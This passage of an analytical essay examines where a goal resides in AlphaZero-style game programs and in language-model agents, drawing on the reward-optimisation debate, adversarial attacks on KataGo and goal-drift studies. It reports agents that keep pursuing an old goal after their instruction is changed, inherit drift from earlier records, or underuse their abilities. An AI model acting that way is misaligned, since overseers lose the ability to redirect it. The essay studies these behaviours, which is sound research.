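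A policy output trained on chess might learn substitutes for the goal of winning in the same way. Safe play and winning probably went together in most of Leela's training games, and the sacrifice puzzles separate them, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun. The parallel is loose, because Leela's network still solves many puzzles that need a sacrifice. But it suggests why a network can play as if it aims to win in familiar positions without having learned exactly that goal.

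### Foresight without an aim

A network may represent what will happen after a move without treating any of it as a goal. The probes in the Leela studies show where a later move will land, but not whether the network favours the line because it ends in checkmate or because it resembles lines that past searches visited often. A network that solves helpmates, chess problems in which both players cooperate to reach checkmate, would need similar information about future moves.

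A more direct test would be to find something inside the network that represents winning and reverse it without changing anything else. If the network then found clever ways to lose, even in positions unlike any it had trained on, that would be good evidence that its moves depend on an aim, whereas merely playing worse would not. None of the three Leela studies tried this. The change that made the network less cautious came closest, but it altered how the network plays for a win rather than which result it plays for.

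Such a test might also fail because the network has no separate representation of the goal to reverse. The value output explicitly estimates the game's outcome, but it isn't used to choose moves when the network plays by its policy output alone. The policy output's tendency to win could be spread across millions of parameters that also handle piece movements, threats and king safety. The network's moves would then tend to win because a search once selected similar moves, even though no part of the network represents winning as a goal.

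## Whether the win condition carries the goal

AlphaZero's goal clearly came from the win condition, which is the only part where the goal is written explicitly and which supplied the evaluator's training labels. It is less clear whether the win condition still carries the goal in the finished program. We can test this by reversing the win condition, so that a player who gives checkmate loses, while leaving the trained network unchanged, and seeing which result the program now plays for.

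### Reversing the win condition

Suppose that AlphaZero is playing White and considering a certain move. A share f of the search's lines through that move end in games that White has won. The other lines stop at unfinished positions, and the evaluator scores each of these at +0.5. Before the reversal, a won game counts as +1, so the move's average is:

f × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − f) = 0.5 + 0.5f

After the reversal, the same finished games count as −1. The evaluator learned under the old scoring and still gives the unfinished positions +0.5, so the average becomes:

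f × (−1) + 0.5 × (1 − f) = 0.5 − 1.5f

The best alternative has an average of 0.2, all of it from unfinished positions, so the reversal doesn't affect it. AlphaZero will switch to the alternative only if 0.5 − 1.5f is below 0.2, that is, if f is more than 20 per cent.

| Share of lines ending in won games (f) | Average before the reversal | Average after the reversal | Choice after the reversal |
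|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | Same move |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.35 | Same move |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.20 | Tie |
| 40% | 0.70 | −0.10 | The alternative |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | The alternative |

In the opening, the search may not reach any finished games. AlphaZero would then play the same moves as before the reversal, still aiming for a checkmate that now counts as a loss.

The example holds the visits fixed and ignores Black's replies, but a real search would shift the visits and account for the replies. A search makes fewer passes through lines that score badly, so on White's moves it would visit fewer lines that end in checkmate, and f would shrink. Black's moves would tend to raise f, because the search treats Black as playing by the new scoring too. Getting mated is a win under that scoring, so the search would favour replies that force White to give mate. White can usually avoid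 it, since few positions leave mate as the only legal move. The real threshold could therefore be well above or below 20 per cent.

The mechanism suggests that AlphaZero would build up an attack as usual, because its evaluator still rates winning positions highly. If it could give mate on the next move, that move would score −1, and a quiet move that kept the attack going would score close to +1. The program would therefore avoid mate and keep dominating the board, perhaps until a rule against endless play made the game a draw.

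A programmer could also do the opposite and put a network trained on reversed results into a program with the ordinary win condition.

| Win condition in play | Scoring the network learned from | Far from the end | With a mate in reach of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | Plays to win | Gives mate |
| Reversed | Ordinary | Plays to win | Avoids giving mate |
| Ordinary | Reversed | Plays to lose | Gives mate |
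| Reversed | Reversed | Plays to lose | Avoids giving mate |

These are deductions from how the search works, not experimental results. If they are right, the intervention test indicates that the coded win condition carries the goal near the end of the game and the network carries it before that.

### Objectives that a user can change

The reversal is artificial, but some programs let users change what counts as a good result without retraining. KataGo is an open-source Go program that, like AlphaZero, learns from self-play and combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search. In the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, KataGo's author calls what the program aims to maximise "utility" and describes it as the sum of a part for winning or losing and a part for the score, which in Go is the margin in points.

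KataGo's example settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, sets the weight of winning and losing at 1.0 and the weights of two score terms at 0.10 and 0.30. The score terms use a curve instead of the raw margin. Users can override any of these weights when they start the program.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe move wins 95 per cent of the time and an ambitious move wins 93 per cent of the time by a larger margin. On a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, the safe move is worth 0.90 and the ambitious move 0.86. If the score adds 0.02 to the safe move and 0.10 to the ambitious one, their utilities are 0.92 and 0.96, and KataGo ranks the ambitious move higher. If a user sets the two score weights to zero, it ranks the safe move higher. The network and the search are the same in both cases, so the change in ranking comes from the weights.

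Unlike the reversal, this change can work in the opening, because the network forecasts the score separately from the result and the weights apply to the forecasts as well as to finished games. Such changes are harder with AlphaZero's value output, because a value of 0 may mean either a certain draw or an even chance of winning and losing with no draws. If a programmer made a draw worth +0.5, the first position would be worth 0.5 and the second would still be worth 0, but the program couldn't distinguish them because the network outputs 0 for both.

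Leela's developers removed this ambiguity in February 2019 by changing the value output to predict separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023). This change also made it easier to add a setting for contempt, the chess-programming term for playing as though the opponent is weaker. Leela Chess Zero's *Releases* describes the setting as a transformation of the value output based on Elo ratings. It makes the program more aggressive against weaker opponents and steers it away from drawish openings.

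The grandmaster Matthew Sadler uses the WDL contempt setting to look for opening ideas. In *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler*, he gives the example of configuring Leela to play White against an opponent rated 400 points lower, and it then tries to sharpen the play. In *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024), the Leela Chess Zero project announced a correction to the adjusted forecasts and expected more realistic forecasts to produce more realistic lines.

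Contempt is closer to a change of belief than to a new goal such as avoiding draws, because the setting changes the forecast of what will happen but not the values of a win, a draw and a loss. A change of belief and a change of goal can produce the same move, as these invented numbers show.

| Setting | Quiet line (win/draw/loss) | Sharp line (win/draw/loss) | Average, quiet | Average, sharp | Choice |
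|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecast, draw worth 0 | 10/85/5 | 35/30/35 | 0.05 | 0.00 | Quiet |
| Forecast for a weaker opponent, draw worth 0 | 20/78/2 | 55/25/20 | 0.18 | 0.35 | Sharp |
| Ordinary forecast, draw worth −0.2 | 10/85/5 | 35/30/35 | −0.12 | −0.06 | Sharp |

KataGo has settings of both kinds. One makes it play as if it were much stronger or weaker than its opponent, which leads it to favour safer or more aggressive moves. Another sets what fraction of a win a draw is worth to White, from 0 to 1, with a default of 0.5. Someone who saw only the moves might not be able to tell which setting a user had changed.

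These programs' aim depends heavily on a few lines of code that assign a value to each forecast outcome. This code is a sort of win condition for unfinished games. AlphaZero has no equivalent because training built both the values of the outcomes and their probabilities into its evaluator.

### The dispute over AlphaZero's aim

AlphaZero is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a score such as the +1 for a win is called a reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), by the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner, argues against describing a trained program as trying to maximise its reward, as many researchers do. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. For example, a person who optimised reward would choose the pleasure of eating pizza over the pizza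 itself.

Turner's main claim is that when an agent gets a reward, training strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the habits of recognising rubbish and picking it up, and none of this requires the robot to think about the reward. He also points out that evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, yet most people don't try to spread them as widely as possible.

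In 2023, Turner added a note that the essay concerns model-free policy gradient methods. These adjust a network towards actions that earned reward, and the network then acts without a model of what will follow. AlphaZero does have such a model, because it searches with an exact rules engine. The writer Gwern Branwen, who publishes as Gwern, objected in an online exchange that AlphaZero and similar programs do aim at reward, and that it was a mistake to treat planning as an annoying exception. His argument has four steps:

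1. When the search reaches a finished game, it uses the actual reward.
2. As the search gets longer, it reaches more finished games, and the network's errors wash out. In the limit, the search has the complete game tree with the true reward at the end of every line.
3. The network is therefore only a cache, a store of approximate results that saves the search from working them out again. Adding a cache to a calculation doesn't change what it calculates.
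4. The network's estimates come from the reward in the first place, and further training corrects their errors.

Gwern concluded that the reward is AlphaZero's main target. For example, the program will sacrifice pieces if its search finds that doing so leads to a win.

Turner replied that AlphaZero as a whole does not directly optimise the reward. He agreed that a system would do so if most of its optimisation came from a search that used the reward itself. But AlphaZero's search mostly uses a learned evaluator, and an evaluator trained on reward may track something that correlated with reward in the past, such as winning, capturing pieces or "something stranger".

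Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, similarly described the program as exploring possible futures and judging them with its learned value function, except in the rare cases where the game is about to end. It therefore plans to make the learned value high. Byrnes added that a learned value function might or might not approach the real reward over time, depending on the algorithm and the environment.

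### How much of the dispute is about words

Nobody in the exchange denied that AlphaZero scores finished games exactly, or that it scores most other positions with the network.

They also largely agree about unlimited search. In AlphaZero's selection rule, the term that rewards exploration keeps growing for a neglected move, so long as the network gives the move a probability above zero. A search that never stopped would eventually try every such move at every turn, and the better moves would take an ever larger share of the visits. The network's estimates would then stop mattering, and Turner's own standard would count the program as optimising reward. (The argument doesn't carry over to MuZero, whose search never consults a coded win condition, however long it runs.)

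Nobody can run such a search. If a chess game lasts 40 moves for each side, with 30 legal moves at every turn, there are about 10¹¹⁸ ways to play it, and AlphaZero examines some 60,000 positions a second. Gwern's limit describes the direction in which more search pushes the program, but not how the program picks a move in the opening, where Byrnes's account is more accurate.

The comparison with a cache holds as long as the calculation stays the same. If a programmer reverses the win condition, the network's outputs are still based on the old one, like a cache that nobody has cleared. In the opening, the program would act on those outdated outputs. More search would eventually replace them, as Gwern says, but within any realistic time limit that would happen only near the end of the game.

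Some of the disagreement is over definitions. Gwern says that a system aims at reward if more search and more training would bring its choices closer to those that earn the most reward. Turner requires that the search for reward mostly determine the choices the system actually makes. A program can meet Gwern's standard without meeting Turner's, and Turner acknowledged that they might be using the phrase differently.

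They also seem to mean different things by "reward". Turner lists winning among the things that merely went along with reward, so for him the reward is the number the code produces, not the checkmate that earns it. In ordinary chess, checkmate and the number always go together. After the reversal they no longer do, and the program would pursue checkmate in the opening and the number near the end.

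The remaining question, how reliably training and search correct the evaluator's mistakes, is a factual one. In the comments on Turner's essay, Paul Christiano argued that a system that understands its situation well will earn more reward by choosing actions for their expected reward than by trying to complete the task, so training should tend to select for systems that do this. Byrnes replied that other features of training might favour a policy that earns slightly less, and that an agent never learns from situations it doesn't explore. Applied to AlphaZero, Christiano's argument suggests that the evaluator should learn not to rely on a substitute for winning, such as material, because self-play includes many games in which the side with more pieces loses. Byrnes's reply suggests that mistakes could persist in positions that self-play rarely reaches.

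### Giving up points to make a win safer

Gwern's own evidence includes the play of Go programs that used Monte Carlo tree search. When ahead, they gave up stones or territory to make the win more certain, and when behind, they took big risks. They scored a game only as won or lost, so a win by half a point was as good as a win by fifty.

A program that had learned to value territory for its own sake would not give up points for a safer win. Suppose one move wins 99 per cent of the time by an average of 2 points, and another wins 95 per cent of the time by an average of 15. On the usual scale, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, their values are 0.98 and 0.90. A program that maximises its chance of winning therefore plays the first move, while one that maximises its expected margin plays the second.

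The two aims differ in this way only because the players are imperfect. With perfect play on both sides, a player who maximised the margin would win every game that could be won, so the wins and losses would not show which aim the player had. A player who is uncertain takes on more risk of losing by trying for a large margin.

Giving up points for a safer win is good evidence that a program's choices serve the win condition and not something that usually accompanies winning, such as territory. It is weaker evidence about which part of the program is responsible. In the older Go programs, the coded win condition scored every pass of the search. In a program like AlphaGo Zero, an evaluator trained only on wins and losses would also rate the safer move higher, even if the search never reached a finished game. Both Gwern and Byrnes would predict this behaviour, though it counts against the evaluator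 tracking territory.

### Games where perfect play is known

In a solved game, researchers can check an agent's every move against a program that plays perfectly to measure how closely the agent's choices follow the true value of each position. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) did this for Connect Four and Chomp.

Chomp starts with a rectangular grid of squares. Players take turns picking a square and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. The top left square is poisoned, and whoever takes it loses. A winning move leaves the opponent in a position from which they cannot force a win, and Kong and colleagues used an exact solver to find these moves.

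The researchers trained AlphaZero-style programs for 20 rounds on Connect Four and 10 on Chomp, with 700 games per round and 800 search passes per move. They then recorded 60 complete self-play games for each version and compared the moves with the solver's. They also tested between 34 and 56 positions reached by random moves. A second version used the same search and the same scoring of finished games, but they added the solver's best moves to the network's training targets.

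| Game | Training | Moves that match the solver | Games without a mistake | Matches in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Ordinary | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 58.9% |
| Connect Four | With solver's moves | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 76.8% |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | Ordinary | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 50.0% |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | With solver's moves | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | Ordinary | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 40.0% |
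| Chomp, 10 × 11 | With solver's moves | 100% | 60 of 60 | 82.9% |

With ordinary training, the programs' first move was a mistake in every game on both rectangular Chomp boards, and their first mistake in Connect Four came within the first two moves on average. In Chomp, they played consistently correctly only late in the game, when little of the board was left. We would expect this if the coded win condition governs the end of the game and the network governs the rest.

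Another possible explanation is that late positions are simpler, so the network may judge them correctly without help. Varying the amount of search would help to separate the two explanations, but Kong and colleagues did not do this. Their results on square boards also show that distance from the end isn't decisive. In the games they printed for 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 boards, the ordinary program matched the solver on every winning turn from the first move. The winning method in square Chomp is simple. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copies on one arm whatever the opponent does on the other. A program can therefore play perfectly far from the end if its network has learned the right pattern.

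The second version is close to an intervention test on the network, because the win condition and the search stayed the same while the network was trained differently. This greatly changed the early moves, and in Connect Four the average first mistake came about four and a half turns later. The result supports Byrnes's view that the learned part controls most of the choices. It doesn't show that the programs had different aims, since both versions still seem to be playing to win and the second is better at it. In the abstract on the conference website, Kong and colleagues describe the second version's Connect Four play as near-perfect, which seems inconsistent with 60 games that all contained a mistake.

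The match rates for Connect Four also understate how strongly the programs pursue a win. The solver ranks quick wins above slow ones, so it can count a move as a mistake even if the move still forces a win. This happens on the fourth turn of one of the printed games. AlphaZero's win condition scores quick and slow wins the same, so under that condition the move was as good as the solver's.

Kong and colleagues also looked for errors in the training labels. In Connect Four, they found 814 positions in which the player to move was losing against perfect play. In 117 of them, or 14.4 per cent, that player went on to win because the opponent failed to take advantage. If such games are used for training, each of those positions is labelled a win. The evaluator then learns who tends to win when two copies of the program play each other, which can differ from who would win with perfect play. This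 is a problem for Gwern's claim that training corrects the evaluator, because both copies can share a blind spot for a long time. Better play by either copy would expose the mistake, so the claim may still hold eventually.

These programs are small and had little training. The Connect Four programs learned from about 14,000 games each, compared with 44 million for AlphaZero in chess. Kong and colleagues caution against applying the results to other games.

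### Attacks that beat strong Go programs

KataGo had far more training than that and plays at a superhuman level, but it has blind spots. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of connected stones around a smaller group and then capturing the ring. People can deal with this shape easily, and a Go expert among the researchers learned to carry out the attack without a computer and beat several superhuman programs with it.

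The attack is a fairly direct test of Gwern's claim that more search washes out the network's errors. KataGo lost to the adversary 97 per cent of the time when it used 4,096 visits a move, where a visit is roughly one pass of the search. Wang and colleagues report that their adversary can beat KataGo even when KataGo uses up to 10 million visits a move. Search does help, since the adversaries win less often as KataGo searches more, but a consistent error in the evaluator can survive a very large amount of it.

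KataGo's developer tried to fix the problem by starting a small share (at first 0.08 per cent) of the self-play games from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, in case the old type of network was to blame.

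| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits a move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Positions with rings (December 2023 network) | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Positions with rings (December 2023 network) | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Positions with rings (May 2024 network) | Another ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
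| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |

Each defence that trained KataGo on known attacks worked well against those attacks, but newly trained adversaries still beat the defended program, usually with a different version of the ring attack. The separately trained adversary needed less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the defended program. The vision transformer also lost to ring attacks, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may rarely see the positions that would reveal its mistake.

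In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones and then can't recapture, because Go forbids a move that repeats an earlier position. The rules engine applies this rule exactly, and the network's input even marks the forbidden moves. As KataGo searches more, the gift attack's success rate falls faster than that of the ring attacks, so the search can correct some of the network's errors much more easily than others.

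Gwern questioned whether the attacks were relevant to the dispute, since networks that play without planning tend to be even more vulnerable. That is a fair defence of planning, but it doesn't affect the point about the evaluator. In these games, KataGo follows its learned estimates of winning even when they lead to a loss an amateur could have avoided. The correction also came partly from outside the program, because self-play had not produced enough of these positions and people had to notice the attack and add them to training.

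A player can walk into a trap while wanting to win, so losing in this way doesn't show that KataGo has some other goal. The program's design also supports treating the evaluator's output as a belief about winning, because the search uses it as a forecast that gives way to actual results. When the search reaches a finished game that the evaluator had judged wrongly, the real result goes into the average, and later passes move away from that line if it is bad for the player choosing.

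## Where the goal sits in a language-model agent

Each part of AlphaZero has a counterpart in a language-model agent, but the parts are much less clearly separated. Hand-written code determines very little of what the agent chooses, and a single neural network determines most of the rest.

### Matching the parts

| AlphaZero | Language-model agent | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Win condition | The instruction | The model has to interpret it |
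| Rules engine | The world, or a test environment | The agent can't rewind it exactly |
| Search procedure | The loop of reasoning and tool calls | Tool calls have real effects |
| Trained network | The language model | It combines knowledge, judgement and trained dispositions |

AlphaZero's win condition returns +1 for checkmate and needs no interpretation. An instruction to repair a piece of software doesn't specify whether the agent may delete a test that keeps failing, so the model has to decide based on what it learned in training. In training and evaluations, a program often scores the agent's work too. This scorer is more like the win condition than the instruction is, but the agent may not have information about how it works.

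AlphaZero's search can try a sacrifice thousands of times and return to the same position each time, but a language-model agent can't unsend an email. *WebOperator* (2025), which adds tree search to web agents, explains that undoing actions is often difficult, though an agent can usually reverse temporary changes to a page. Earlier work dealt with this by resetting the site and repeating every step up to the desired point, which works only if the site responds the same way the second time.

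The loop is most like a search when the model reasons in writing before it acts, because it can then compare several options without trying any of them. But the same network suggests the actions, predicts their results (somewhat as MuZero does with its learned model) and judges which action is best. No separate procedure adds up scores for the options.

That network also contains dispositions from its training, such as a tendency to be helpful. Replacing the network changes the agent's knowledge, judgement and dispositions all at once, so the intervention test is harder to interpret than it is for AlphaZero.

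(Some writers call the language model itself a "simulator", because it can produce text in the manner of many different characters. This is a different use of the word. AlphaZero's simulator works out positions in a game, and nobody would attribute goals to the positions.)

### Changing the instruction

*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stock-trading simulation that suits the intervention test well. A language-model agent manages a fund and is instructed either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The two aims call for different stocks, so the agent's purchases show which one it is pursuing. News articles and emails from stakeholders push it towards the other aim without ordering it to change.

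*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the simulation to reverse an agent's goal partway through. The agent pursued profit for 15 simulated quarters. The researchers then rewrote the original instruction to ask for low emissions and ran the agent for 10 more. The GPT and Gemini models they tested switched to the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons at length before answering usually switched.

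Giving a language-model agent a new instruction is close to reversing AlphaZero's win condition without retraining the network, except that AlphaZero's network has no input for the new scoring. A language model processes its instruction again at every step, so a new instruction can affect its choices from the start, though whether it does depends on the model.

The instruction's wording also matters. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues compared an instruction that explicitly told the agent to use its whole budget, including the stocks it already held, with one that left this out. GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently only with the explicit version. They suggest that a model may be uncertain what a vague instruction means, or may interpret it to fit its existing preferences.

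An agent may also receive two conflicting instructions. Menon and colleagues used the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions, to tell agents to maximise profit, then added a user message asking for low emissions. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 pursued profit in every run, while the Gemini models and the standard Sonnet consistently followed the user. In effect, the model determined which of two win conditions applied, whereas AlphaZero has only one.

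### Changing the record

Menon and colleagues tested how much an agent's record of its earlier steps matters. They had an older model, GPT-4o-mini, run the fund for 30 steps, during which it drifted from its instruction to maximise profit. Other models then took over with the same instruction and GPT-4o-mini's record in their context. All the newer models had kept to the instruction, apart from minor fluctuations, when they ran the fund for 30 steps from the start, but several of them continued the drift after taking over from GPT-4o-mini.

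AlphaZero would be much harder to mislead in this way. If it took over a chess game from a program that had been trying to lose, it would start from a bad position, but we would expect it to play for a win. Its network takes the last few positions as input, but nothing makes it continue in the same style.

Losing the instruction in a long record was not the main cause of the drift. Arike and colleagues tested agents that had to make money first and then switch to cutting emissions once the fund was large enough. Most agents drifted more when the first phase was longer. But when the researchers replaced that phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one meaningless symbol, the drift was much smaller in nearly every case.

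Next, Arike and colleagues kept the messages to the agent but replaced its own responses with random strings. Drift increased with the number of random responses, which suggests that agents tend to copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. They call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. It also can't show that the agents had adopted the goal of making money, because an agent that copied nonsense would fail to trade.

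A model can fail to follow an instruction without pursuing another goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures what fraction of a model's error comes from variation between repeated attempts at a task. The fraction is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction. Only consistent mistakes look like the pursuit of a wrong goal, and even they may have another cause.

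Both kinds of failure seem to occur in the trading experiments. When Menon and colleagues reversed the goal, models almost always followed one goal or the other completely, so those that failed to switch were consistently pursuing the old one. When models inherited a record of a long first phase devoted to emissions, most recognised that the goal was now profit and put new money into profitable stocks, but did not sell the environmental stocks they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift because the instruction told the agents to use the whole budget, though it could also be described as pursuing the right goal badly.

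### Changing the model

The results for four of the models, which all worked in the same simulation, show how much depends on the model itself.

| Model | After the instruction is reversed | After taking over a drifting record | When the user contradicts the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Switches | Keeps to the instruction | Follows the system prompt |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (standard) | Switches | Continues the drift | Follows the user |
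| Qwen3-235B | Keeps the old goal | Continues the drift | Follows the system prompt more often than most |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | Usually switches | Recognises the goal but pursues it imperfectly | Follows the system prompt more often than the standard version |

Trained dispositions probably account for some of these differences. Arike and colleagues found that emails caused the most drift when they appealed to the agent's helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers commonly train for. An email saying that the agent could help pension funds by seeking higher returns caused more drift than a blunt demand. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave agents programming tasks and a constraint to respect. The agents were much more likely to break some constraints than others, and the paper lists the model's values, outside pressure and the length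 of the record as likely factors.

The intervention test therefore gives a positive result for the instruction, the record and the model. The instruction usually supplies the goal's content, but the model determines how the instruction is interpreted and how much weight it gets against everything else in the record. If carrying a goal means making choices depend on it, the model is the strongest candidate.

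This evidence comes mostly from one artificial setting with two opposed goals, and from models released in 2024 and 2025. When Menon and colleagues repeated the takeover experiment in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to rank patients, every newer model except Qwen3-235B recovered well.

### An agent in a grid world

Researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether it has information about its goal and uses it to choose actions. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI language model, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model received a text picture of a grid with walls and had to reach a goal square by moving up, down, left or right. The task is much like a closed game, so the researchers could calculate the best moves exactly.

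They first compared the agent's moves with those best moves. They used five grid sizes, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and six wall densities, with 10 grids per combination and 10 attempts at each grid. The agent's moves were optimal 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. It made no mistakes in grids without walls, but its accuracy fell to 66.6 per cent in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent was not simply relying on a habit such as going right.

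Next, the researchers added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In a third grid, which had two equally short routes, the agent took the one with a useless key 67.3 per cent of the time.

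The maze agents in the goal misgeneralisation experiments learned to collect useless keys through rewards in that maze. Arghal and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS-20B's tendency to pursue keys may come from text in which keys bring progress in games. If so, part of what guides this agent comes from its training and competes with the goal in its instruction.

The researchers then trained probes on the model's activations. The first probe took the activations and the coordinates of a square and predicted whether the square was open or held a wall, the agent or the goal. It was right about 70 per cent of the time. A simpler probe was right only 39.1 per cent of the time on the 11 × 11 grids, where the first probe did best. The model's map was imprecise, in that the first probe rarely missed the goal but often marked neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its best single guess was on average less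 than two squares from the goal.

Arghal and colleagues tested whether the agent's actions fit its own map of the grid, including the map's mistakes. They worked out the best moves for each decoded map, and 82.5 per cent of the agent's actions matched them. On average, 57.9 per cent of the actions that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the agent's errors came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

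This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is not very strong. A wrong map will make some mistakes look correct by chance, since there are only four possible moves. Under most conditions, the real grid also predicted the agent's actions slightly better than the decoded maps did. The researchers think this is because they reduced each blurred map to one location for the agent and one for the goal. The match did improve when they allowed several candidate locations.

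A second kind of probe predicted the agent's next ten moves at once, so it couldn't use one predicted move to guess the next. The researchers applied both kinds of probe before and after the model's written reasoning.

| What the probe predicted | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the grid's squares | About 75% | About 60% |
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |

When applied before the agent reasoned, the probe got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, it was more accurate before reasoning than after. Random guessing is easy to beat, however, because a sensible path often continues in the same direction and rarely reverses.

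Reasoning therefore seems to shift what the model represents from a broad map of the grid towards the next action. This is a little like AlphaZero's search, which reduces a large tree of positions to one move. The comparison is limited because the written reasoning remains available to the model, so some of the map and the plan may now be in the text instead of the activations.

Arghal and colleagues also tried activation patching, the method that linked future moves to the choice of a first move in Leela's network. They used altered grids in which the agent or the goal had moved. Patching changed the model's actions only when applied to every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the action. Patching a single layer where the probes had read the map had no effect. The probes therefore show that the information is available, but not that the model uses it in that form.

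Searching for goals inside a model also assumes that researchers can list and specify the possible goals in advance, as Rajcic and Søgaard point out. In the grid world, the goal is one of at most 225 squares. There is no similar list for an agent that runs a business or repairs software.

### How fully models use their abilities

An agent may fail at a task because it isn't able to do it or because it doesn't make full use of what it can do. A measure such as MEG mixes the two together. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate them by comparing an agent's result with the best result its abilities would allow:

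goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result with its abilities − random result)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, full use of its abilities would give 18 cm, and the agent's towers average 17 cm, so its score is 2/3. A weaker agent whose abilities allow only 16 cm scores 1 if it builds towers of 16 cm.

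In the real version of this task, the agent could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. To estimate how accurately it could measure, the researchers separately had it find the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that measured every block with the same accuracy and picked the two that seemed tallest. In other tasks, the agent had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random disruptions during building.

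Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. They all took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully.

The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, which suggests that this tendency depends more on the model than on the particular instruction. Everitt and colleagues also added encouragement ("really go for it") or discouragement to the instruction. In their tests with Gemini 2.0 Flash, both had some effect, but encouragement did not bring the model close to full use of its abilities. So the instruction set the model's goal but had only limited influence on how hard it tried.

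AlphaZero has no equivalent to this shortfall because a programmer sets the number of passes or the time for each move, and the search uses the full amount whether or not the position matters.

The score depends on the assumption that models make a full effort on small tasks. It also measures only the goal in the instruction. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or finish promptly, and a model that takes few measurements may be serving those aims instead. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the results may not hold for newer ones. The researchers also left out models that reason at length because these often invented the environment's replies.

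### A language model that writes the rules engine

In some systems, a language model supplies parts of a game agent instead of playing the game itself. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a description of a game's rules and records of five games played at random. The model wrote a program with functions for the legal moves, the position after each move, the end of the game and the rewards. The researchers tested this program against the recorded games and returned any errors to the model until every test passed or the attempts ran out. An ordinary Monte Carlo tree search then used the program to choose moves, running 1,000 simulations for each one.

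The tests covered ten games, including four invented so that the model could not have seen them in training. In the five games where players see everything, the search beat Gemini 2.5 Pro when Gemini chose moves on its own, and it played about as well as a search that used the real rules. In the other five, which include hidden information such as an opponent's cards, the search matched or beat Gemini in all but one.

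Like AlphaZero's programmers, Gemini here writes the rules and the win condition before play and takes no part in choosing moves, so it doesn't need winning as a goal. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar design and lists a separate function that returns each player's payoff at the end of the game. If a programmer reversed the sign of that payoff, the search would look for moves that lead to a loss.

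The reversal would often take effect sooner than in AlphaZero. In most of the games, the search scored each new leaf by playing ten random games from it to the end, so the written win condition determined every score, even in the opening. But for some games, Lehrach and colleagues also had Gemini write a function that estimates the value of an unfinished position. That function could still score positions by the old goal after the reversal, as AlphaZero's trained evaluator would, although a programmer could read and correct it.

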